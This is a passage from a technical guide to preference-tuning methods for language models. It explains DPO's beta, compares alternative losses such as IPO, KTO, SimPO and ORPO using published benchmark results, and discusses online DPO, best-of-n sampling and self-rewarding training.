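Δ = (1/β) × log(β/τ − 1)

Kruzhilov estimates τ at about 0.0006 for these runs. With a beta of 0.001, the gradient is below this threshold from the start, so the policy doesn't move. The formula gives a gap of about 460 for a beta of 0.003, 275 for 0.01 and 51 for 0.1. It is more reliable for the overall pattern than for exact gaps, because τ combines several effects, including noise and the limited length of training.

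Most developers won't see this effect at ordinary settings because they usually train with AdamW. This optimizer divides each update by a running measure of the gradient's size, which largely cancels the extra factor of beta. Kruzhilov calculates that the cancellation works well for betas between 0.01 and 0.2. It fails only at extremely small values. With AdamW, a beta of 0.001 still trained the Qwen model normally, but values of 10⁻⁶ and below left it close to the reference.

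The problem with comparing losses matters more in practice. The loss depends on beta times the gap, so a gap of 40 with a beta of 0.01 gives the same loss as a gap of 20 with a beta of 0.02. Kruzhilov trained two models on UltraFeedback with these betas, using SGD and a learning rate twice as high for the smaller beta. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but one model's KL divergence was about three times the other's, and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. A developer who compares several betas should therefore log the KL divergence and the unscaled gap. The misleading loss may also explain part of Mahadik's result.

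Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss that removes the extra factor:

loss = (1/β) × log((1 + exp(−β × Δ)) / 2)

The new loss has the same minimum as the ordinary DPO loss, but beta no longer multiplies the gradient. If beta is zero, the gradient with respect to Δ is constant, so training pushes every pair apart with the same strength indefinitely, much like the unlikelihood method. Runs with beta set to zero were less stable than runs with a positive beta. Kruzhilov claims only that the new loss makes the settings easier to understand, not that it produces better models than ordinary DPO with a well-chosen learning rate. The experiments used models of up to 4 billion parameters and trained only a small set of added weights, so the size of the effect could differ when larger models are trained in full.

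DPO's beta is also ambiguous because it depends on how random raters' choices are. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes a fixed amount of randomness. If the real amount is s, DPO's beta corresponds to the weight of RLHF's KL penalty divided by s. A beta of 0.1 could mean a penalty weight of 0.1 with s at 1, or a penalty weight of 0.2 with s at 2. Both cases fit the preference pairs equally well, which is another reason to choose beta by testing it instead of reusing a value from an RLHF run.

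### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The simplest task was to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on IMDb reviews and used it to generate four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. A sentiment classifier ranked the continuations, which gave six pairs per opening. The classifier also served as the true reward, so they could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given amount of drift.

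Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's actual scores. Since PPO and DPO had the same objective, PPO's lower reward means that its runs missed better policies for that objective. The result is good evidence that DPO was easier to optimize on this task, but an experiment with a small model writing film reviews is weak evidence about chat.

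For summarization, the researchers trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 then judged the results against human-written summaries. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57% when the *temperature*, which controls randomness in sampling, was zero. PPO got much worse at higher temperatures, while DPO was more stable. Further SFT on the preferred summaries barely improved the starting model.

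The researchers also asked people to compare DPO and PPO summaries directly, and people preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when its instructions asked for a concise summary, but only 47% when they didn't, so the wording of the instructions changed which method won. Rafailov and colleagues found that without that request, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries. The human result is more trustworthy, though with so few judgements the true figure could be several points higher or lower.

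The same models then summarized news articles, which neither had seen during preference tuning. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO. This suggests that what DPO had learned wasn't specific to Reddit, even though DPO, unlike PPO, hadn't trained on additional unlabeled Reddit prompts.

The dialogue experiment used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 helpful and harmless conversations. No suitable SFT model was available, so the researchers first trained Pythia 2.8B to imitate the chosen answers, then used the result as the starting point and reference model for DPO. GPT-4 rated the tuned model's answers above the chosen answers in the test set. They were about as good as those from a method that needs much more computation, which samples 128 answers to each prompt and uses a reward model to pick the best.

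This experiment doesn't really compare DPO with PPO. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model but couldn't find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia model, so they used the 128-sample method as a rough substitute. GPT-4's judging was also imperfect. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model correctly answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 called the dataset's preferred answer, 11, accurate.

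## Other direct losses and what separates them

DPO scores each answer by its log-ratio, compares the scores of the two answers in a pair, and keeps widening the gap between them, but more weakly as the gap grows. Other direct losses change at least one of these steps.

### SLiC-HF and IPO: stopping at a margin

Liu and colleagues write the SLiC-HF loss as

loss = max(0, δ − log π(chosen) + log π(rejected)) − λ × log π(target)

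The first term is a *hinge* loss. If δ is 1 and the chosen and rejected answers have log-probabilities of −40 and −40.4, the gap is 0.4 and the loss is 0.6. Once the gap reaches 1, the loss is zero and this term stops affecting the policy. The second term is the ordinary SFT loss on a target answer, which is either from the SFT data or the best-ranked answer the SFT model generated. It keeps the policy close to good text, so SLiC-HF doesn't need a reference model.

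This loss is biased by length because it compares total log-probabilities, which are lower for longer answers. If a chosen answer of 200 tokens has a log-probability of −100 and a rejected answer of 50 tokens has one of −35, the gap is −65 and the hinge loss is 66, mostly because the chosen answer is longer. DPO largely avoids this problem because its log-ratio subtracts the reference model's total, which is also lower for the longer answer.

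IPO keeps DPO's log-ratios but changes the target gap between them. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so every preference looks unanimous, and under Bradley-Terry a unanimous preference implies an infinite gap in scores. With beta at 0.1, DPO gives the chosen answer a 99% probability of being preferred when the gap between the log-ratios is 46 and 99.9% when it is 69, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Beta therefore does little to limit drift when every preference looks unanimous.

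IPO replaces the sigmoid with a squared error. If Δ is the gap between the two log-ratios, then

loss = (Δ − 1/(2β))²

With beta at 0.1, the target gap is 5. Gaps of 4 and 6 both give a loss of 1, so training pulls the answers back together if they move too far apart. If raters disagree, the best gap is smaller. When 75% of labels favour one answer, the pulls towards +5 and −5 balance at a gap of 2.5, whereas DPO's loss is lowest at a gap of about 11.

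IPO uses the same four log-probabilities as DPO, so it takes about as much compute to run. As with DPO, the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so both can still become less probable. Beta also needs care because the target it sets differs between versions of IPO. Raheja and Pochhi give a version with a target of 1/β, which would be 10 here.

### KTO: learning from single answers

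A thumbs-up button produces ratings of single answers, which DPO can't use. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a loss for such data. They based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. For an answer with log-ratio r, the loss is

good answer: λ_good × [1 − sigmoid(β × (r − z))]

bad answer: λ_bad × [1 − sigmoid(β × (z − r))]

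The reference point z is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose beta is 0.1, λ is 1, z is 2 and a good answer has a log-ratio of 12. The loss is 1 minus the sigmoid of 0.1 × (12 − 2), which is 0.27. If the policy had reached the same log-ratio by drifting from the reference model on answers in general, z might have risen to 7, and the loss would be 0.38. The policy therefore lowers the loss more by learning what is specifically good about the answer.

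Measuring z properly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead estimates z by pairing each prompt in a batch with an answer to a different prompt and averaging the log-ratios, replacing a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased and requires an extra pass through the models.

KTO also gives surprising labels less weight than DPO does. If DPO's margin for a pair is −5, the policy strongly favours the rejected answer, and the pair gets 99% of the maximum weight. A good answer that is equally far below KTO's reference point gets a weight of less than 1%. This protects the policy from wrong labels, but KTO can also ignore a correct label that is hard to learn.

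Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that when raters disagree, DPO's ideal solution can favour the minority's choice. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the warm reply and beta is 0.1. DPO's ideal solution takes the ratio of the warm reply's probability to the blunt one's under the reference model and multiplies it by about 58. If the reference model made the blunt reply 100 times more probable than the warm one, the blunt reply remains more probable. With equal weights for good and bad answers, a KTO update still moves the policy towards the majority's choice. DPO's result follows from its objective, which includes staying close to the reference model, but a developer may still not want that outcome.

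A developer can use the two λ values to correct for unequal numbers of good and bad answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest keeping the total weight on good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight on bad ones. If there are ten bad answers for each good one and λ_bad is 1, λ_good would be between 10 and 15.

### SimPO and ORPO: removing the reference model

A tuned model writes answers without consulting a reference model, so Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argue that training shouldn't score answers with one either. After DPO training, they looked at the pairs in which the chosen answer had the higher implicit reward. In almost half of them, it still had a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected answer. SimPO uses that average as the score:

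loss = −log sigmoid(β × average log-probability of chosen − β × average log-probability of rejected − γ)

In the earlier example, the 200-token chosen answer averages −0.5 per token and the 50-token rejected answer averages −0.7. SimPO therefore ranks the chosen answer higher, with a lead of 0.2 per token, although its total log-probability is 65 lower. The margin γ increases the lead needed to reach a given loss. With beta at 2 and γ at 1, the expression inside the sigmoid is 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6, and the loss is 1.04. The lead has to grow to 0.5 per token to bring that expression to zero. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows further, so γ doesn't set a stopping point as IPO's target does.

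Both changes helped in Meng and colleagues' tests. With a Mistral 7B SFT model, SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.5%. Setting γ to zero lowered it to 16.8%. Removing the division by length lowered it to 11.9% and led the model to write long, repetitive answers. Meng and colleagues recommend a beta between 2 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. This beta is much larger than DPO's usual 0.1 because it multiplies an average instead of a sum.

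SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less GPU memory than a standard DPO implementation, though Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO can match its memory use by running the reference model separately. SimPO has no term that penalizes drift from the starting model, so it relies on a low learning rate and varied data to limit drift. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with well-chosen settings, but they warn that a model could reach a low loss while its answers get worse.

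ORPO goes further and combines SFT with preference learning. Let p be an answer's average probability per token, meaning the exponential of its average log-probability, and let its odds be p / (1 − p). The loss is

loss = −log p(chosen) − λ × log sigmoid(log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected))

For the same two answers, p is 0.61 for the chosen one and 0.50 for the rejected one. Their log-odds are 0.43 and −0.01, so the preference term is 0.49 before weighting. The SFT term is 0.5. With λ at 0.1, the total loss is 0.55, most of it from the SFT term, which trains the model to imitate the chosen answer.

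ORPO can start from a pretrained model, which saves a training stage, but this may not be the best way to use it. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, show that the preference term can be rewritten as

−log p(chosen) − log(1 − p(rejected)) + a correction

ORPO's preference term, when expanded, already contains the SFT loss, so a separate SFT term may be redundant. One study found that ORPO worked better after a separate SFT stage, with the SFT term removed from the loss and a beta added to scale the log-odds. Meng and colleagues also got better results from ORPO when starting from an SFT checkpoint.

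### Choosing by data, memory and starting model

| Loss | Labels | Reference model | SFT first | When to consider it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | Yes | Default for pairs |
| SLiC-HF | Pairs and target answers | No | Yes | A fixed margin is enough and the answers have similar lengths |
| IPO | Pairs | Yes | Yes | The labels are nearly unanimous and DPO drifts too far |
| KTO | Single answers marked good or bad | Yes | Usually | There are no pairs, or far more bad answers than good ones |
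| SimPO | Pairs | No | Yes | Memory is limited and there is time to tune γ |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | Optional, but it helps | There is no SFT checkpoint and only one training run is possible |

Storing the reference log-probabilities in advance saves memory with DPO and IPO. This is harder with KTO because it also pairs prompts with mismatched answers, and those pairs depend on how the program forms each batch.

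Ethayarajh and colleagues claim that KTO works without SFT if the pretrained model is good enough. Their Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well without it. With Llama 3 8B, skipping SFT slightly raised the AlpacaEval score, from 10.6 to 11.3, but lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 60.2% to 57.9%. Developers who already have an SFT checkpoint have little reason not to use it. Training a new one may take little data, because Gorbatovski and colleagues found that most direct methods reached at least 95% of their full score with 5–10% of the SFT data.

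### The case for SimPO and KTO

Meng and colleagues compared the losses on four starting models. They trained two of them on UltraChat with SFT, then tuned them on UltraFeedback pairs. The other two were released chat models, which they tuned on answers those models had written. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Loss | Mistral 7B SFT | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B SFT | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
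|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 24.1% | 12.3% | 26.9% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 24.5% | 14.2% | 33.1% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

On all four models, SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points and the other four losses trailed DPO. The measure adjusts for length, so SimPO's lead doesn't come simply from longer answers. Meng and colleagues say they tuned every method carefully. So even the strongest published case for a new loss supports DPO over most of the alternatives.

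SimPO also has some support from real users. Tuning Gemma 2 9B with it moved the model from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, then the highest rank of any model under 10 billion parameters. But that model's training pairs were labelled with a stronger reward model, so the improvement could have come as much from the labels as from the loss.

The best argument for KTO is that it can use data DPO can't. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good answers from a dataset, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model tuned with KTO on the remainder still beat one tuned with DPO on the full set. With Mistral 7B, they kept only one answer per prompt, which left no pairs and cut the data by 72%. KTO's win rate was 63.1%, compared with 60.0% for DPO on the full data. Each win rate has a margin of error of more than three points, so the Mistral result shows only that KTO did about as well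 as DPO.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also claim that KTO can beat DPO when pairs are available. Starting from Zephyr's SFT model, KTO reached 53.5% on GSM8K and DPO reached 40.0%. Meng and colleagues' chat results favor DPO. The learning rate may partly explain the difference, because Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO's best rate is usually two to ten times DPO's. They recommend KTO for good-or-bad labels and for noisy or contradictory preferences, and expect DPO to do better when the pairs are clean and consistent.

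### Testing the losses under the same conditions

Each new loss comes with experiments by its proposers, so independent comparisons are useful. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of beta and four learning rates for each method. They used Llama 3B and 8B and Mistral 7B for summarization and chat, and Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B for maths. After this hyperparameter search, every alternative did about as well as DPO or worse.

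The most important difference between losses in their study was whether they were *pairwise* or *pointwise*. A pairwise loss, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO or ORPO, depends on the gap between the two answers' scores, while a pointwise loss raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's separately. Suppose the chosen answer has a log-ratio of −2 and the rejected answer has one of −6. DPO uses only the gap of 4, but a pointwise loss also tries to raise the −2, even if something about the prompt has lowered both log-ratios equally. Pairwise losses generally did better, and using odds instead of log-ratios made little difference. The study didn't include KTO, which scores answers singly but measures them against a shared reference point, so the result only weakly suggests that KTO wastes some information when pairs are available.

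Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran a broader comparison with less tuning. Li used the OXRL training program for about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All the training data came from GSM8K's grade-school maths problems. SFT used the reference solutions, and the preference methods used pairs of the model's own answers. The project took about 235 GPU-hours and cost roughly $700.

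In the largest experiment, Li trained the 1.5B model with 20 direct losses, including DPO, using five random seeds for each. On GSM8K, DPO averaged 49.8%, ORPO came first with 53.9%, and SimPO came last with 38.2%. Because some of the 19 comparisons with DPO could look significant by chance, Li required a p-value below 0.05/19, or 0.0026. ORPO's p-value was 0.013, so its lead over DPO was not significant. The only significant difference from DPO was SimPO's lower score.

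Li also compared a smaller group of methods at several sizes:

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| GRPO, token-level version | 32.5% | 58.0% | Not run |

Between 1.5B and 7B, SimPO went from worst to best, and SFT went from the best offline method to the worst. The token-level version of GRPO led at 1.5B but used 2.8 GPU-hours per run, versus 0.33 for DPO. Two other GRPO variants did much worse at that size, scoring 39.6% and 5.2%. At 3B, SimPO scored below the starting model, but all the 3B results are hard to interpret because the starting model scored 10.7% when its answers had to follow the exact format and 62.9% when they didn't.

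Format also affects the result at 7B, where SimPO's first place depends on how the test extracts answers. With a looser check that searches the output for the answer, SimPO scored 81.0%, behind DPO at 85.0%, IPO at 83.1% and KTO at 82.5%. Li discusses format as a cause of the reversal but still recommends SimPO for models of this size.

SimPO's poor results on small models may come partly from its settings. Li says the 20-loss experiment used each method's published defaults, but lists a beta of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5 for SimPO. To reach the margin with these values, the chosen answer needs a log-probability lead of 5 per token, which makes its tokens about 150 times as probable as the rejected answer's. The settings Meng and colleagues recommend require a lead of only 0.2 to 0.75. Li's version would therefore keep pushing the answers apart at nearly full strength long after theirs had weakened.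 This doesn't explain why the same settings worked at 7B. KTO may also have been at a disadvantage, because Li used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every method, a fifth of the rate KTO's developers recommend.

The finding that no loss beats DPO is also weaker than it sounds. Li claims the experiment could reliably detect a difference of one percentage point, but ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not statistically significant. A software error had fixed the order of the training data, and for 12 of the 20 losses, all five seeds finished with exactly the same training loss, so those runs weren't independent repeats. Li corrected the error and retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. SimPO stayed last, but IPO beat DPO by 3.2 points on average, and its worst run was better than DPO's best. The experiment is good evidence against large, general gains from changing the loss, but it can't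 rule out gains of a few points.

The results also call for caution because the study is a preprint by a single author, covers one family of models and mostly tests grade-school maths. At 7B, Li trained only a small set of added weights, using *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). LoRA and full training gave similar results at 3B, but nobody knows whether the 7B ranking would hold under full training. The methods also differed much less on other tasks. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, five methods at 1.5B scored within 0.54 points of one another, compared with a spread of 19.3 points on GSM8K. On three general reasoning tests, the trained models' averages were within 0.47 points of one another.

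Li cites an even larger comparison, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025) by Spangher and colleagues, which covers 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs. With about 200 runs per algorithm across different tasks, rewards and settings, it can address the tuning problem that Li's study leaves open. But it used only one model size, so it can't show whether rankings change with scale.

Meng and colleagues found that SimPO clearly outperformed DPO, but Gorbatovski and colleagues did not. Both groups tuned their methods, trained on UltraChat and UltraFeedback, and tested on AlpacaEval 2. Gorbatovski and colleagues had no new method to promote, which makes their result somewhat more credible, but SimPO takes little enough compute that a developer with preference pairs can test it against DPO directly. The comparison should use the full-size model, a separate learning-rate search for each loss, and SimPO's recommended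 β and γ.

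## Generating fresh answers without policy gradients

Rejection sampling and online DPO train the policy on answers it has recently generated, as RLHF does, but they update it with a supervised or pairwise loss instead of a policy gradient.

### Rejection sampling and best-of-n

Rejection sampling fine-tunes the policy on the best of its n answers to each prompt, as scored by a reward model. If four answers to the nervous speaker's question score 0.4, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0, only the last enters the training set. With 10,000 prompts and n at 16, the policy generates 160,000 answers to produce 10,000 training examples. Meta used this kind of training for Llama 2, its 2023 open model.

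Rejection sampling discards the losing answers, whereas RLOO would give the answer that scored 0.4 an advantage of about −0.97 and make it less probable. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a softer version of rejection sampling, which weights the SFT loss using scores from an AI judge. It reports better results than both online DPO with AI feedback and online RLHF.

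*Best-of-n sampling* selects answers the same way as rejection sampling, but does so when a user asks a question. The model generates n answers, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This leaves the weights unchanged but requires n answers for every question. Rejection sampling generates the extra answers during training instead, to train a model whose first answer resembles the best of n.

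Best-of-n sampling amounts to a new policy, and there is a limit to how far this policy can drift from the model that writes the answers:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-n also has a limited win rate against the original model when the same reward model scores both. Suppose n + 1 answers are drawn from the original model, with n given to best-of-n and one left as the opponent. Each is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-n wins at most n/(n + 1) of the time, and less if there are ties.

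| n | Largest possible KL divergence | Largest possible win rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 128 | 3.86 | 99.2% |

The KL formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers treat it as exact. If a model writes the warm reply half the time and the blunt one half the time, best-of-4 gives the blunt reply only when all four samples are blunt, which happens one time in 16. The formula gives a divergence of 0.64, but the actual divergence is 0.46 and never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n gets. The formula is more accurate when every answer is improbable, as with most long answers.

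Beirami and colleagues found that, in a toy model with three possible answers, best-of-n's win rate was very close to the highest possible for its KL divergence. They also studied a version that keeps sampling until an answer reaches a fixed score. If a quarter of answers pass, this version takes four samples on average, with a divergence of 1.39 and a win rate of 87.5%. Best-of-10 has about the same divergence and a win rate of about 91%, but takes ten samples.

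These results describe the selection procedure, which a model fine-tuned on the selected answers only approximates. If the model imitated the selected answers perfectly, two rounds of rejection sampling with n = 4 would produce the same policy as one round with n = 16, because the best of four answers that are each the best of four is the best of 16. Repeated rounds can therefore cause a lot of drift even when n is small. The win rates also don't measure whether people would agree with the reward model.

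### One round of online DPO

Online DPO uses the losing answers too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version that works like this:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one.
4. The DPO loss updates the policy.
5. The updated policy writes new answers, and the process repeats.

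Of the four answers above, the ones that scored 2.0 and 0.4 form the pair. DPO uses only their order, not the 1.6 gap between their scores. The developer needs a reward model or judge but no value model.

The policy's weights now determine both which answers appear in the pair and how probable those answers are. An exact gradient of the average loss would have to account for both effects. The usual implementation treats the sampled answers and their labels as fixed data and differentiates only the DPO loss, so it needs no policy gradient. The disadvantage is that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher average reward.

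### How often to refresh the answers and the reference

Fully online training refreshes the model that generates the answers after every update, and offline training never refreshes it. *Semi-online* training falls in between. *Iterative DPO* usually means refreshing the model only after a full pass through the prompts. The terms overlap, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that methods that collect answers in batches are, strictly speaking, only partially online.

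A larger s makes training easier to run. With s at 10, the generating model stays the same for ten updates, so other machines can write and score all the answers for those updates in parallel, rather than waiting for each update as they must when s is 1.

The developer also has to decide whether to refresh the reference model. Suppose the log-ratio gap for a pair has reached 4 with beta at 0.1, giving the pair a weight of 0.40. Replacing the reference with the current policy resets the gap to zero and the weight to 0.5. Training then pushes the two answers apart more strongly again, without the pull back towards the original SFT model that a fixed reference provides.

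A fixed reference isn't always safer, though. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the reference fixed when training on chat. On maths, a fixed reference made training more likely to collapse into very short answers, so they refreshed it together with the generating model. Early in maths training, short answers were more often correct than long ones, so the model may have learned from the preference pairs to favour short answers. Developers should track answer length whether the reference is fixed or refreshed.

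### Testing online AI feedback

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence for online training. At each step, the policy, Google's PaLM 2-XS, wrote two answers to a prompt. The much larger PaLM 2-L compared them in both orders to reduce position bias, and the policy then trained on that preference with a direct loss. The offline runs used human preferences that others had already collected.

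Human raters preferred online DPO's Reddit summaries 64% of the time and offline DPO's 8% of the time, and called the rest ties. Online DPO also beat offline DPO on helpfulness (59% to 20%) and harmlessness (60% to 4%), and the online versions of IPO and SLiC beat their offline versions on summaries by similar or larger margins. In a four-way comparison of summaries, raters picked online DPO 58% of the time and RLHF 6%. Models trained with online DPO wrote longer answers, but raters also scored them higher than other methods' answers of the same length.

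This experiment changed two things at once, since the online runs used fresh answers labeled by a language model, while the offline runs used old answers labeled by humans. The results depended heavily on which model supplied the labels. With Gemini Pro judging the summaries, online DPO beat offline DPO 82% of the time when PaLM 2-L supplied the labels, but only 47% with the smaller PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS.

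An AI judge makes the training goal easy to change. When Guo and colleagues prompted the judge to prefer "helpful and very short" answers, the average answer length fell from about 120 tokens to 40. Human quality scores fell from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.26, still slightly above the SFT model's 3.19.

### From offline to online in stages

Lanchantin and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which the main difference between the offline and online runs was how often the answers were refreshed. The offline pairs came from the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and both kinds of run used the same source of labels. For chat, they took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and scored the answers with the reward model Athene-RM-8B. For maths, a program checked the answers, and each pair had a random correct answer and a random incorrect one. The maths runs therefore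 tested the DPO loss but not preference learning.

| Training | Refresh | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9% | Unstable | Unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 updates | Not reported | 78.7% | 49.8 |
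| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Math500 is a set of competition problems, and Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user prompts. GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval 2 answers, with an adjustment for length, and GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard answers.

On maths, refreshing every 100 updates was enough for the full benefit. In chat, refreshing every ten updates nearly matched fully online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but was 7.4 points behind on Arena-Hard, a gap larger than the reported uncertainty. The claim that semi-online and online training perform about equally is therefore well supported for maths but not for every chat test. GRPO and online DPO each scored higher on one of the two chat tests, so the policy gradient gave no consistent advantage.

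Along with the large chat gains, answers grew longer during training because the reward model tended to score longer answers higher, so the researchers chose checkpoints using a reward adjusted for length. Online DPO on chat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. The same model scored 62.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as the judge. The larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 43.5% but was far better at maths. Training on chat and maths prompts in the same batches avoided the drop in maths, reaching 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2.

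Online training on maths also greatly reduced the randomness of the model's token choices. Adding a term to the loss to preserve that randomness didn't reliably fix the problem. All these runs started from one 8-billion-parameter model, so the best value of s could differ for another model.

### When fresh answers don't help

Results from 2026 are mixed. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* attributes part of iterative DPO's advantage to its separate preference model, which started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy but captured preferences better than offline DPO's implicit reward did. If this is right, some of the benefit credited to fresh answers comes from better labels.

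*CroCo* (2026), which studies preference tuning across languages, found no benefit from online training. On Danish tasks, offline DPO raised EuroLLM-9B's average score by about 0.6 points by step 200 and held it there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy is rewarded for features that the reward model overvalues, so it writes more answers with those features and is rewarded again. In offline training, the reward model labels the data only once, so the policy can't keep finding new errors to exploit.

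*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports a similar problem with labels from a weak model. Its variant of DPO worked consistently better offline than online on Qwen2.5-3B. As training went on, the policy's new answers became less like the ones the weak model had learned to label.

Online training is more likely to help when the labeller is strong and stays accurate as the answers change. A developer can test this by having people label a few hundred answer pairs from the first round of training and a few hundred from a later one. If the labeller agrees with people less often in the later round, more rounds could make the policy worse.

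### Letting the model judge its own answers

In *self-rewarding* training, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the policy also serves as the judge. It generates several answers, compares or scores them, trains on the resulting pairs and repeats the process with the updated model. This can work because recognizing a better answer is often easier than writing one. Because the policy and the judge are the same model, the judge can also improve with training.

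Guo and colleagues tested something close to this when they used PaLM 2-XS to label answers from a PaLM 2-XS policy. The policy beat its SFT starting point 82% of the time, and human raters gave it 3.41 out of 5, about the same as the RLHF model's 3.38. But the judge was a separate model, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when the judge changes along with the policy.

The main risk is that the model, when judging, prefers the same mistakes it makes when writing. Suppose it gives a false date in 60% of its answers and the correct date in the rest, and always prefers the false date when judging. If it writes two answers per prompt, 48% of the pairs will contain one of each, and training on those pairs will make the false date more common. Training with an independent judge that picked the correct date 80% of the time would make the correct date more common instead.

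A fixed judge can make the same error, but its standards don't change during training. In self-rewarding training, an update that makes the policy more confident in the false date may also make it a more confident judge. The model's own scores can then keep rising while its answers get worse, so the developer needs to have people or a different judge check each round.

### Preferences that don't reduce to one score

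All the methods so far give each answer a score or behave as though it had one. *Nash learning from human feedback* drops this assumption and treats preference tuning as a game between two policies. Raheja and Pochhi define its goal as a policy π\* that wins at least as often as it loses against any other policy π:

P(π\* beats π) ≥ P(π beats π\*)

Suppose raters prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would give all three the same score, so always giving A would score as well as any other policy. But a policy that always gives C would beat one that always gives A 73% of the time. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent, so it is the solution to the game.

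*Self-play preference optimization* (SPPO), from 2024, approaches this kind of solution by having the policy compete with its previous version. The previous version writes several answers, and a preference model estimates how often each would beat that version's other answers. A squared loss then trains the new policy towards a target for each answer:

log(π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)) = η × (win rate of y − 1/2)

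When η is 10, an answer that wins 70% of the time has a target of +2, and one that wins 30% of the time has a target of −2. SPPO therefore uses how often each answer wins, whereas DPO uses only which answer won.

Game-based methods are closely related to the direct losses. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models Through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that IPO, when trained online, is equivalent to Nash-MD, an algorithm for Nash learning. The practical drawback of game-based methods is the extra labelling. A reward model can score eight answers in eight passes, but comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge compares each pair in both orders.

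## Choosing between reinforcement learning and direct methods

RLHF and DPO both aim to raise the average reward, with a penalty, scaled by beta, for drifting from the reference model. They can also use the same preference pairs. Lambert stresses that direct methods solve the same problem with "literally the same data".

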